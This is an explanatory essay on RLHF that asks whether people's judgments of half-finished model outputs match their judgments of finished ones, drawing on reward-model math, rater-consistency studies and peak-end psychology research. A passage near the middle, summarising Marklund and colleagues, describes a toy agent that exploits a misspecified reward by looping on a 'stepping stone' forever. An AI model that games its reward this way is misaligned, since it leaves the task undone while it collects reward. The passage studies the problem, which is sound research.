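# Do human judgments of partial model outputs agree with judgments of finished ones?

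## How human judgments become reward, and when they can be taken

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare or rate outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write a formula for good work. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

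*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and each choice took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code.

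The contractors in that experiment judged only fragments of games, and the researchers used those judgments to build a reward for whole games. People who train chatbots usually have a rater read a finished response and give one verdict on all of it. It isn't obvious that these two kinds of human feedback would produce the same reward.

Human preference is no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the two main alternatives. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer. For open-ended tasks, a language model can grade each response against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human preference data may matter less over time, but say it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

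### From a choice to a score

Most commonly, a rater sees a prompt with two responses side by side and picks one. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces a choice. Some interfaces instead ask for a rating of a single response, either from 1 to 5 or as a thumbs up or down. These ratings are quick to give but hard to keep consistent, because the rater has no other response to compare against. Raters can also rank several responses. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained model from OpenAI, they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

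Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. The winner may still be a bad answer, because it only has to be better than the alternative.

The next step turns these choices into numbers. A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to score outputs, and the usual recipe for fitting one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the gap between the scores:

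$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Say response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. Then $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, so the formula predicts that a rater picks A with probability 4.48 / 6.13, or about 73 per cent. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95.

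In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. Lambert gives the training loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, a gap of about 1 fits best, so wavering or divided raters produce small gaps between scores.

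Christiano and colleagues extended this formula by scoring each moment of a clip separately and taking the clip's score to be the sum. They also allowed a 10 per cent chance that the human had answered at random. Summing gives a good moment at the start the same weight as an equally good one at the end, which assumes that people are indifferent to timing, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. This assumption contradicts the peak-end rule, the finding that people remember an experience roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last one.

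Once the reward model exists, it trains the system. The system, which researchers call the policy and write $\pi$, takes a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$. The reward model scores the response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever quirks the reward model happens to like, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

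$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \right)$$

The second term measures how much the two models' response probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. As Lambert explains, a language model normally receives one reward for the complete response, with no time discounting. A 600-word answer therefore gets a single number, which contains no information about which words earned it.

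### Where a rater could step in

Developers don't have to wait until the end of a run to collect human judgments. Suppose a user tells an assistant that a recipe for four takes 300 g of rice, asks how much six people need, and wants the amount on a shopping list. The possible run below has five points where developers could stop and ask a person for a judgment.

| $t$ | Where the rater steps in | What has just appeared |
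|---|---|---|
| 1 | After a reasoning step | 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g each, and 75 × 6 = 450 g |
| 2 | After an action | The assistant writes "rice, 45 g" on the list |
| 3 | After a sentence | The reply opens by stating, correctly, that six people need 450 g |
| 4 | After a turn | The reply closes by confirming that the rice is on the list |
| 5 | At the end | The user spots the slip, the assistant changes the entry to 450 g, and the conversation stops |

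A rater at $t = 1$ has seen only correct arithmetic. The same rater would be unhappy at $t = 2$, then happy again at $t = 3$ if they read the reply without opening the list. A rater who judges the finished run could reasonably call it fine, because the list is now right, or poor, because the user had to catch the mistake.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls this choice the granularity of feedback and describes a trade-off. A person judging a whole episode has context, but the learning algorithm must work out which part was responsible for the judgment. Judging single steps makes that much easier but is often tedious or impractical for the person. Judgments of single steps, called step labels, have become a specialised kind of training data for reasoning models.

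In a conversation with several turns, developers normally collect a preference only on the last reply, according to Lambert. When they do collect one at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the reply the rater chose. Nobody then sees how it would have gone after the rejected reply, so nobody can check whether the rater would have regretted rejecting it.

A finished output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ has $T$ parts, which may be words, sentences, reasoning steps, actions or turns. The *prefix* $y_{\le t}$ is everything produced up to and including part $t$. A *momentary judgment*, $m_t$, is a rating or choice that a person makes as part $t$ arrives, without having seen any later parts. A *retrospective judgment*, $w$ (for "whole"), is a rating or choice about the entire output, made after it has ended. Even $m_T$, made as the last part arrives, can differ from $w$, because the person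 is judging how the output is going at that moment rather than how it was overall.

The empirical question is for which outputs, at what point, and in which direction $m_t$ and $w$ diverge. The normative question is which of them should count as reward when they do. Measurement can answer the empirical question, but measurement alone can't settle the normative one. For example, a reader who enjoys an explanation for a minute and then learns that its central claim is false has made two sincere judgments, and someone has to decide which of them the model should learn from.

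No published study appears to have had people judge the same language-model responses both partway through and once finished. Most of the evidence on whether these judgments agree is therefore indirect. It comes from the psychology of remembered experiences and from studies in which people rated conversations, reasoning steps and robots.

### Two measures of agreement

One way to measure agreement is to show a rater the prefixes of two responses to the same prompt, record which one the rater prefers, and then do the same with the finished responses. Agreement is the share of pairs for which the rater prefers the same response both times. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent agreement on average if ties are not allowed.

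The other way is to compute the correlation between the scores $m_t$ and $w$ across many outputs. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Correlation and pairwise agreement can give very different answers. For example, raters might score two responses to each of two prompts. They give the prefixes 50 and 52 on the first prompt, and 80 and 82 on the second. They give the finished responses 52 and 50 on the first, and 82 and 80 on the second. The correlation across the four responses is 0.99, but pairwise agreement is zero because the preferred response flipped on both prompts. The high correlation reflects the difference in answer quality between the two prompts, which doesn't help a reward model that learns from comparisons within a prompt.

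Real data show a milder version of this gap. In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, a study of how people choose between uncertain health outcomes, subjects who faced the same choice again gave the same answer 76 per cent of the time. Yet the values inferred from the original and repeated rounds had rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. The repeated choices were close calls, so a tiny shift in valuation could change the answer. Anyone who claims that early and late judgments "agree" therefore has to state which measure they used.

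### Why full agreement is out of reach

When subjects answered the same question twice, they gave the same answer only 76 per cent of the time. Since people are inconsistent even about an identical item, we can't expect their judgments of a prefix to always match their judgments of the finished version.

The most relevant measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries, and only one response in each pair drew on stored memories about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 per cent). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had originally called one response "much" better (73.9 per cent), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly"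 better (58.6 per cent).

Several design details affect how far to trust that number. The scale included "about the same", so a participant who changed from a mild preference to a tie was counted as inconsistent, just like one who reversed their preference, which lowers the figure. But the researchers used a language model to screen 100 candidate pairs per participant and keep the 15 with the most substantial differences. Ordinary pairs are more alike and might well be judged less consistently. The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, which they aren't because they come from only ten people, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 57 to 77 per cent.

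Other repeat tests give similar results. Subjects in *Experience and rationality under risk* repeated 70.8 per cent of their choices between risky options, again near the point of indifference, and reversal rates of up to a third are common in studies of risky choice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the aspect of similarity, and never moved by more than one point. These ratings look steadier, but similarity judgments are probably easier to repeat than preferences.

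Repeat data on chatbot preferences are scarce because developers rarely ask the same person to rate the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues got around this by searching PRISM, a public dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, for near-duplicate exchanges that one person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and may have had no stable preference about it.

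*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold a choice they have just made. Fifty annotators picked the better of two AI responses and then justified their pick. On 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the rejected response, labelled as the chosen one. Annotators failed to notice the swap 91 per cent of the time. This suggests that many of these preferences are weakly held. It doesn't show that the original choices were random, because the annotators no longer had both texts in view, and some wrote justifications that fitted the response they had really picked.

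Agreement between different people is separate from self-consistency. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the labels. The memory study's participants agreed with themselves slightly less often, 68.0 per cent of the time, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to mean much. The right baseline for comparing early and late judgments is how often one person agrees with themselves when judging the same thing twice.

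A simple model shows that 68 per cent is a benchmark for agreement rather than a hard limit. Suppose a rater has a settled preference in each pair and reports it correctly with probability $q$ each time. Two reports then match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $q = 0.8$. If judgments of prefixes reflected the same preference and were just as noisy, they would match the retrospective ones 68 per cent of the time. If they were free of noise, they would match 80 per cent of the time. The model is crude, since $q$ is higher for strong preferences than for slight ones. Memory could also push agreement above 68 per cent, because a rater who judges a prefix and then the full response a minute later may stick with the first answer.

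If an experiment found that preferences between prefixes matched preferences between finished responses 65 per cent of the time, people's ordinary inconsistency could explain nearly all of the other 35 per cent. To measure how often seeing the ending changed people's minds, the experimenters would need a control group that judged the finished pair twice, with the same delay between judgments.

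## Three things a rating of an unfinished output can mean

A rater who gives a half-written answer 6 out of 10 could be grading the text so far, guessing what the finished answer will deserve, or reporting how it feels to read at that moment. Each kind of rating relates differently to the retrospective judgment $w$.

The *running total* is the quality that the output has accumulated to date. If part $i$ contributes quality $q_i$, then after part $t$ the total is

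$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} q_i$$

The *forecast* is the retrospective score that the rater expects, given the prefix:

$$F_t = \mathbb{E}[\, w \mid y_{\le t} \,]$$

*Instant utility* is how good or bad an experience is at one moment, as the person reports it at that moment. It depends on the part that has just arrived and on everything the reader saw before it:

$$u_t = u(y_t \,;\, y_{<t})$$

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of methods for training software agents, makes a similar distinction. Some algorithms treat a trainer's live feedback as a rating of the current decision alone, and others as a rating that already includes a forecast of future behaviour. Both are designed on the assumption that trainers rate how well the agent is doing rather than how pleasant it is to watch.

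Suppose a user describes their phone use and asks which of three plans is cheapest. The rater awards 2 points for each plan's correct monthly cost and 4 points for the right recommendation, for a maximum of 10. Halfway through, the answer includes two correct costs, so the running total is 4. The rater knows that 80 per cent of the time this assistant gets both the third cost and the recommendation right, for a final score of 10. Otherwise it gets both wrong and the score stays at 4. The forecast is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. At this point the rater is reading a dense paragraph about call charges and would give the experience a 2.

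So one person can sincerely score the same half-finished answer at 4, 8.8 or 2. Once the answer ends, the running total and the forecast must both equal $w$, because there is nothing left to add or predict. Instant utility can still differ from $w$, because an otherwise perfect answer can end with a tedious disclaimer.

### How often a good forecast should be wrong

A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. Suppose a rater reads the openings of two responses and is 70 per cent sure they will prefer response A once both are finished. If the rater is calibrated, they will end up preferring B in 30 per cent of such pairs. Those reversals aren't mistakes, since a rater who never reversed would have been underconfident.

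For a calibrated rater, the expected agreement between early and final choices is the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability, at the time of the early choice, that the rater will choose A in the end. If the rater is 55 per cent sure on half the pairs and 90 per cent sure on the rest, the two choices should match 72.5 per cent of the time. On average, this figure can't fall as the rater sees more text.

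Noise in the final verdict lowers agreement. Suppose the rater is 70 per cent sure which response they will really favour, but reports a settled preference correctly only 80 per cent of the time, as in the simple model of repeat ratings above. Agreement then drops to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 per cent.

Scores obey a related rule. Averaged over everything that could come next, a calibrated forecast doesn't move:

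$$\mathbb{E}[\, F_{t+1} - F_t \mid y_{\le t} \,] = 0$$

If a rater knew that the next sentence would raise their estimate by half a point on average, they should raise it now. In the phone example, the forecast rises by 1.2 with probability 0.8 and falls by 4.8 with probability 0.2, so the average change is zero.

It follows that the forecast error $w - F_t$ is uncorrelated with the forecast itself, which fixes the correlation between early and final scores:

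$$\text{corr}(F_t, w) = \frac{\text{SD}(F_t)}{\text{SD}(w)}$$

Good early forecasts vary less than finished scores because the rater doesn't yet know much. If finished scores have a standard deviation of 2 and good forecasts have one of 1.2, the correlation should be 0.6, so a modest correlation isn't evidence of bad judgment.

If finished answers score 0.8 points below their forecasts on average, however, the drift is systematic and raters are expecting too much. Drift can also be systematic when the average revision is zero. For example, raters might forecast 8 for answers with confident openings and 6 for equally many answers with hesitant ones, and both groups might score 7 when finished. The revisions cancel out, but the raters were wrong about both groups. Any feature of the prefix that predicts the direction of the revision reveals an error in the forecasts.

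This test applies only to forecasts. A running total for a decent answer climbs from 0 towards 10, so low early ratings don't show pessimism. Ratings of instant utility can rise or fall without indicating bias. An experimenter who finds that early ratings are lower than final ones therefore has to know what the raters were rating before concluding that they were biased. Calibration is also specific to a population of outputs, so someone with well-founded expectations of one assistant may make forecasts that drift badly for a stronger one.

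### What people judge when they compare fragments

The best evidence on what people judge by default comes from a driving game. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared two formulas for predicting people's choices between segments. A segment is part of a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions in one run.

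The first formula is *partial return*, the sum of rewards within the segment. This is a running total, and it is what Christiano and colleagues assumed when they added up the moments of a clip. The alternative is *regret*, which measures how far the segment fell short of the best possible behaviour. When chance plays no role, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right)$$

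Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that ideal behaviour would collect from state $s$ onwards. Each formula, partial return or negative regret, then supplies the score in the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve.

Suppose each step earns a reward of −1 until a vehicle reaches its goal, and two vehicles start six steps away. One drives two steps towards the goal and the other drives two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return formula predicts an even split. The first vehicle's regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. The second is now eight steps away, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, and the regret formula predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first.

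The formulas can also give opposite rankings. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The car about to crash has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has brought a penalty so far.

The researchers taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. Moves cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road, reaching the destination paid 50, and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After dropping people who failed a comprehension test or preferred to hit a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

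Regret predicted those judgments modestly better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62. A coin flip would score 0.69. These losses mean that the choices people actually made were typically given a probability of about 57 per cent under regret and 54 per cent under partial return. Subjects could also answer "same", which neither formula can predict, so ties pull both percentages towards 50. Even so, neither formula predicts individual choices well.

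A more direct test held the difference in partial return fixed at 1 or 2 dollars. People still tended to prefer the segment that had improved the van's prospects more, with rank correlations of around 0.3. This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a fragment. However, the subjects had learned the exact rewards before judging, which a rater reading half an essay can't do.

Regret also differs somewhat from the forecast $F_t$, because it assumes the best possible continuation, whereas $F_t$ depends on what this particular system will probably do next. The distinction between regret and partial return disappears when two segments of a deterministic task start in the same state and both run to the end. By the same logic, the distinction matters little for finished answers to the same prompt but a great deal for unfinished ones.

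People may also compare a step with what they have come to expect. In an experiment from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The dog behaved badly, passably or well for two rounds, then always took the passable route in the third. Participants rated every step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round received an average rating of 9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved passably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well. Measured by regret, that step is equally bad in all three cases. The people whose dog had behaved badly seem to have been rating an improvement, or perhaps the good news that the dog was about to avoid the forbidden cells.

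### Instructions can change the question

People can judge any of these things, so a developer might tell them which one to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the delivery game. They measured whether each intervention made people's choices fit the intended formula better than a control group's did.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
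|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number beside each segment | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear shift |
| Reword the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

The wording of a question affects people's judgments, but it doesn't reliably produce the intended one. The control question in the rewording test was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgments of partial return, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgments of regret. Nine people per group is too few to conclude that the regret wording does nothing, especially as people in the control groups already leaned towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleporting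 tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with" to encourage judgments of where each path left the van, but the significant shift was towards regret.

Instructions can even change what a trainer's silence means. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes an experiment in which researchers told some trainers that the agent would take silence as approval, and others that it would take it as criticism. The agent learned well only if it interpreted silence the way its trainer had been told it would.

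For text, the rubric in *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) is unusually explicit. GPT-4 scored responses sentence by sentence on five aspects, with a separate prompt for each. The completeness rating must "either increase or stay the same, never decrease" as the response proceeds, and each level of the scale describes the response "up to this sentence". If a user asks three questions, the score should go up as the response answers each one.

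That makes completeness a running total rather than a forecast. Revisions to a calibrated forecast average zero, so a forecast that sometimes rises must also sometimes fall. Clarity is rated on a separate scale that penalises ambiguity and repetition, and Li and colleagues expect it to decline as responses grow longer. Clarity is closer to instant utility, though it still describes the text rather than the reader's experience.

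To get one score per response, the researchers later used the last sentence's score for completeness and clarity, the average across sentences for helpfulness and correctness, and the minimum for safety. Using the last score is clearly right for completeness, because it already reflects everything before it, and averaging would penalise an answer for having once been unfinished.

These labels show that a rubric can specify a running total, but they are weak evidence of how people judge prefixes. GPT-4 gave its scores with the entire response in its prompt, so they weren't strictly momentary judgments. Five people then checked each of 500 sampled items. By majority vote, they accepted 84.7 per cent of the completeness labels, the lowest share of the five aspects, and 91.1 per cent of the clarity labels.

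### When the learner assumes the wrong judgment

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when people judge regret but the training algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm estimates the *optimal advantage* of each action. This is how much worse the action is than the best one available, so the best action in every state scores zero and the others score below zero.

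If this estimate is exact, using it as the reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. The agent also learns faster, because each score already includes the action's long-term consequences.

The estimates aren't exact, though. Comparisons between segments of equal length reveal only differences in score, so the learned scores may all be too high or too low. If they are too high, an agent can earn a positive total by repeating a loop, and it will never finish the task. If they are too low, every extra step lowers the total, so the agent ends the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared this mistaken use of the scores with taking the highest-scoring action. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which method would do better. Adding dummy steps worth zero after the end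 of each task reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The same paper reinterprets chatbot training. Developers usually reward each reply on its own and ignore later turns, which is hard to justify if the score is an ordinary reward. If raters are instead judging advantage, their choices already take the rest of the conversation into account.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that raters may be wrong about the future. For example, a person might want a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly believe that leaving by the left edge makes it reappear on the right. They would then prefer the robot to go left. A learner that assumes preferences reflect regret, and that the person understands the grid, will infer that they value the left edge for its own sake.

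Marklund and Van Roy's alternative, *bootstrapped return*, adds the rater's own estimate of future reward, correct or not, to the partial return. If $w$ is a sum of rewards, bootstrapped return equals the forecast $F_t$. The learner fits goals and expectations separately, so it can attribute the odd preference to a mistaken belief. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, this method recovers the person's actual goals. They also point out that a chess player may prefer positions where the opponent has lost their queen, but only because the player wants to win.

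*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly things can go when a learner confuses the two. In its example, an agent can collect a large prize only by waiting a long time in a neutral state and then passing through a stepping stone with a reward of −1. After the prize, the wait begins again. People would rate the stepping stone highly because the prize comes next. If developers reward the agent for that promise at every step, its best strategy is to stay on the stepping stone forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. If the prize is large enough and the wait long enough, mixing even a little promise into the reward has this effect.

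This is consistent with the harmless case. Optimal advantage compares each action with the best alternative from the same position, so lingering on the stepping stone scores below zero. The problem comes from rewarding a promising position itself, and the same distinction matters when developers build rewards from changes in forecasts. The theorem covers only this toy example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in any setting where valuable outcomes are rare and promising positions are easy to occupy.

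### Three hard cases

Consider a model that spends a page on an induction that fails, notices, and then gives a short, correct proof by contradiction. At the end of the first page, the running total is close to zero because none of that work survives. The forecast depends on which model is writing. If this one rescues 40 per cent of such starts, the right forecast is 0.4, and the eventual success doesn't make it wrong. Some labels on reasoning steps record this chance of reaching a correct answer. Regret counts only the added length, because an ideal prover could abandon the induction immediately. Since an ideal writer can rescue almost any opening, regret is a poor guide to prefixes written by fallible systems.

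A joke's setup is worth almost nothing alone, and its contribution depends on a punchline that hasn't arrived. No fixed $q_i$ can capture that, so a running total is the wrong formula. A forecast still makes sense, but if two jokes share a setup and one has a good punchline while the other has a terrible one, a rater who stops before the punchline has no basis for scoring them differently. If the finished jokes deserve different scores, no early score can match both.

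An answer opens with the confident but false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, followed by a lively explanation based on it. A reader who believes the claim rates the opening highly, then learns that it is wrong. If the rating was a running total of quality, it was mistaken from the start, because the opening was never good. If it was a forecast, it may have been reasonable, provided that most of this system's confident openings turn out to be correct. If it measured instant utility, it needs no correction, because the reader did enjoy the paragraph. If the reader never discovers the error, the momentary and retrospective judgments can agree perfectly while both reward a false claim.

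## How people judge past experiences: peaks, endings and neglected duration

For decades, psychologists have asked people how an experience feels while it lasts and then, once it is over, how it was. Each person gives a series of momentary judgments $m_t$, which are reports of instant utility, and a retrospective judgment $w$ of the same experience. The experience is usually unpleasant.

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish instant utility from *remembered utility*, a person's overall evaluation of a past experience, and *decision utility*, the weight an outcome carries in a choice. Economists infer decision utility from choices and usually assume that it reflects how good the experience will be. The paper's counterexample is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he removes the toast. By the next morning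 he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and their decision utilities are equal even though one hurts him.

People with normal memories can make a similar mistake if they misremember how an experience felt. To identify such mistakes, the paper compares choices with *total utility*, the sum of instant utility over an episode. Whether total utility is the right standard is a separate, normative question. In AI training, a rating of a finished response is closest to remembered utility, and a choice between two responses is closest to decision utility.

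### The arithmetic of a better ending

In symbols, the peak-end rule predicts remembered utility from this score:

$$\text{peak-end score} = \frac{u_{\text{peak}} + u_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

Suppose a patient reports discomfort of 2, 5 and 8 at equal intervals, and then the procedure stops. In a second version, the procedure continues while the discomfort eases, and the reports are 2, 5, 8, 5 and 3.

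| Discomfort reports | Total | Mean | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 5, 3 | 23 | 4.6 | (8 + 3) / 2 = 5.5 |

The longer version contains all the discomfort of the shorter one plus some more, so its total discomfort is higher. But its peak-end score is lower, so the peak-end rule predicts that the patient will remember it as milder.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early test by Varey and Kahneman. Subjects saw discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, then judged how bad the whole episode had been. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. An equal-weight combination of the peak and final ratings explained 94 per cent of the variance in their judgments, and adding duration explained only another 3 per cent.

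Those subjects violated temporal monotonicity, the rule that extra pain at the end of an episode can only make it worse. Their judgments can't have been sums, but they could have been averages, because the mean also falls in both examples. An added moment lowers the mean if it is milder than the average so far, and lowers the peak-end score if it is milder than the previous ending. The two measures move in different directions only when the added moment falls between those two values. If the patient's fourth report is 6, for example, the mean rises from 5 to 5.25 while the peak-end score drops from 8 to 7. Showing that a mild ending improves people's memories is therefore weaker evidence for the peak-end rule than it first appears.

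The distinction between a sum and an average also matters for reward models. Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by summing the scores of its moments. Averaging them would have ranked clips of equal length in the same order. Chatbot responses vary in length, so the two rules can rank them differently.

### Films, hospitals and cold water

*Back to Bentham?* summarises an experiment in which Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people sixteen short, plotless films. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes, and each person saw only one version of each film. Viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment, then rated how much pleasure or discomfort each film had given them overall.

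The peak-end average of the knob readings had a mean correlation of 0.77 with the later ratings for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for that average, duration had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.06 and −0.02), a result known as duration neglect.

Length still had an indirect effect. Viewers remembered longer unpleasant films as worse because their discomfort tended to build up, which gave those films a worse peak and a worse ending. Raters could mark down a tedious chatbot response in the same way, even if they gave no thought to its length.

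Redelmeier and Kahneman then studied the question at a Toronto hospital, where colonoscopy patients reported their pain every minute and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, and some took more than an hour. Overall ratings correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with duration. Shadmehr (2013), in *Surprisingly, when we recall a painful experience we seem not*, gives the number of patients as 154. With that sample size, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.03 runs from about −0.13 to 0.19, so the study rules out a large effect of duration but not a small one.

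The hospital study also included people judging someone else's experience, as annotators of conversations do. For 53 patients, an observer estimated the pain each minute instead of asking about it. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. The doctors' overall ratings followed the same pattern as the patients' and depended little on duration.

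*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested whether a better ending causes a better memory, which these correlations can't show. It was a randomised trial with 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was mildly uncomfortable but less painful than what came before, and it made procedures about a minute longer on average. The patients did not know which version they had received.

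| Average for each group | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0 to 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain throughout | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Later rating of total discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The difference of 0.5 in the later ratings is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). It is also close to the 0.45 predicted by the peak-end rule, based on the groups' average scores of 5.3 and 4.85. In the extended group, 8.3 per cent of patients ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, compared with 14.0 per cent in the other group.

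The trial is less decisive about total pain. Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 99 for the standard group and 97 for the extended one. The extended group happened to report slightly less pain earlier on, which roughly cancelled out the added minute. So the trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves people's memories, but the group that remembered less pain had not measurably suffered more.

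Average pain also seems to have predicted later ratings about as well as the peak-end rule could have. Across all patients, later ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain and 0.33 with final pain. Redelmeier and colleagues don't give a figure for peak and end combined, but unless those two were negatively correlated, their average couldn't have had a correlation above about 0.55 with later ratings. The correlation with duration was 0.10, which is tiny but, in a sample this large, probably not zero.

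Better memories had at most a modest effect on behaviour. Over the following years, 53 per cent of the extended group and 48 per cent of the standard group came back for another colonoscopy. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

The cold-water experiment in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* comes closest to a real choice of more pain over less. In one trial, thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the other, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C. Half had the longer trial first. Some minutes later, the students chose which trial to repeat.

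Twenty-two of the 32 participants chose the longer trial, even though the shorter one would have minimised their pain. People who had felt the pain ease were more likely to choose the longer trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the extra half-minute, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

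On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that information when choosing. After comparing the durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The students' choices had a correlation of 0.80 with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable overall and only 0.16 with their judgments of duration.

Kahneman and colleagues doubt that these students would have kept a hand in the water if someone had offered them a towel after 60 seconds. If they are right, a person would have chosen to stop during the longer trial but favoured that trial a few minutes later. The experiment didn't include the towel offer, so the judgment during the trial is conjecture, although every student pulled his hand out quickly when allowed to.

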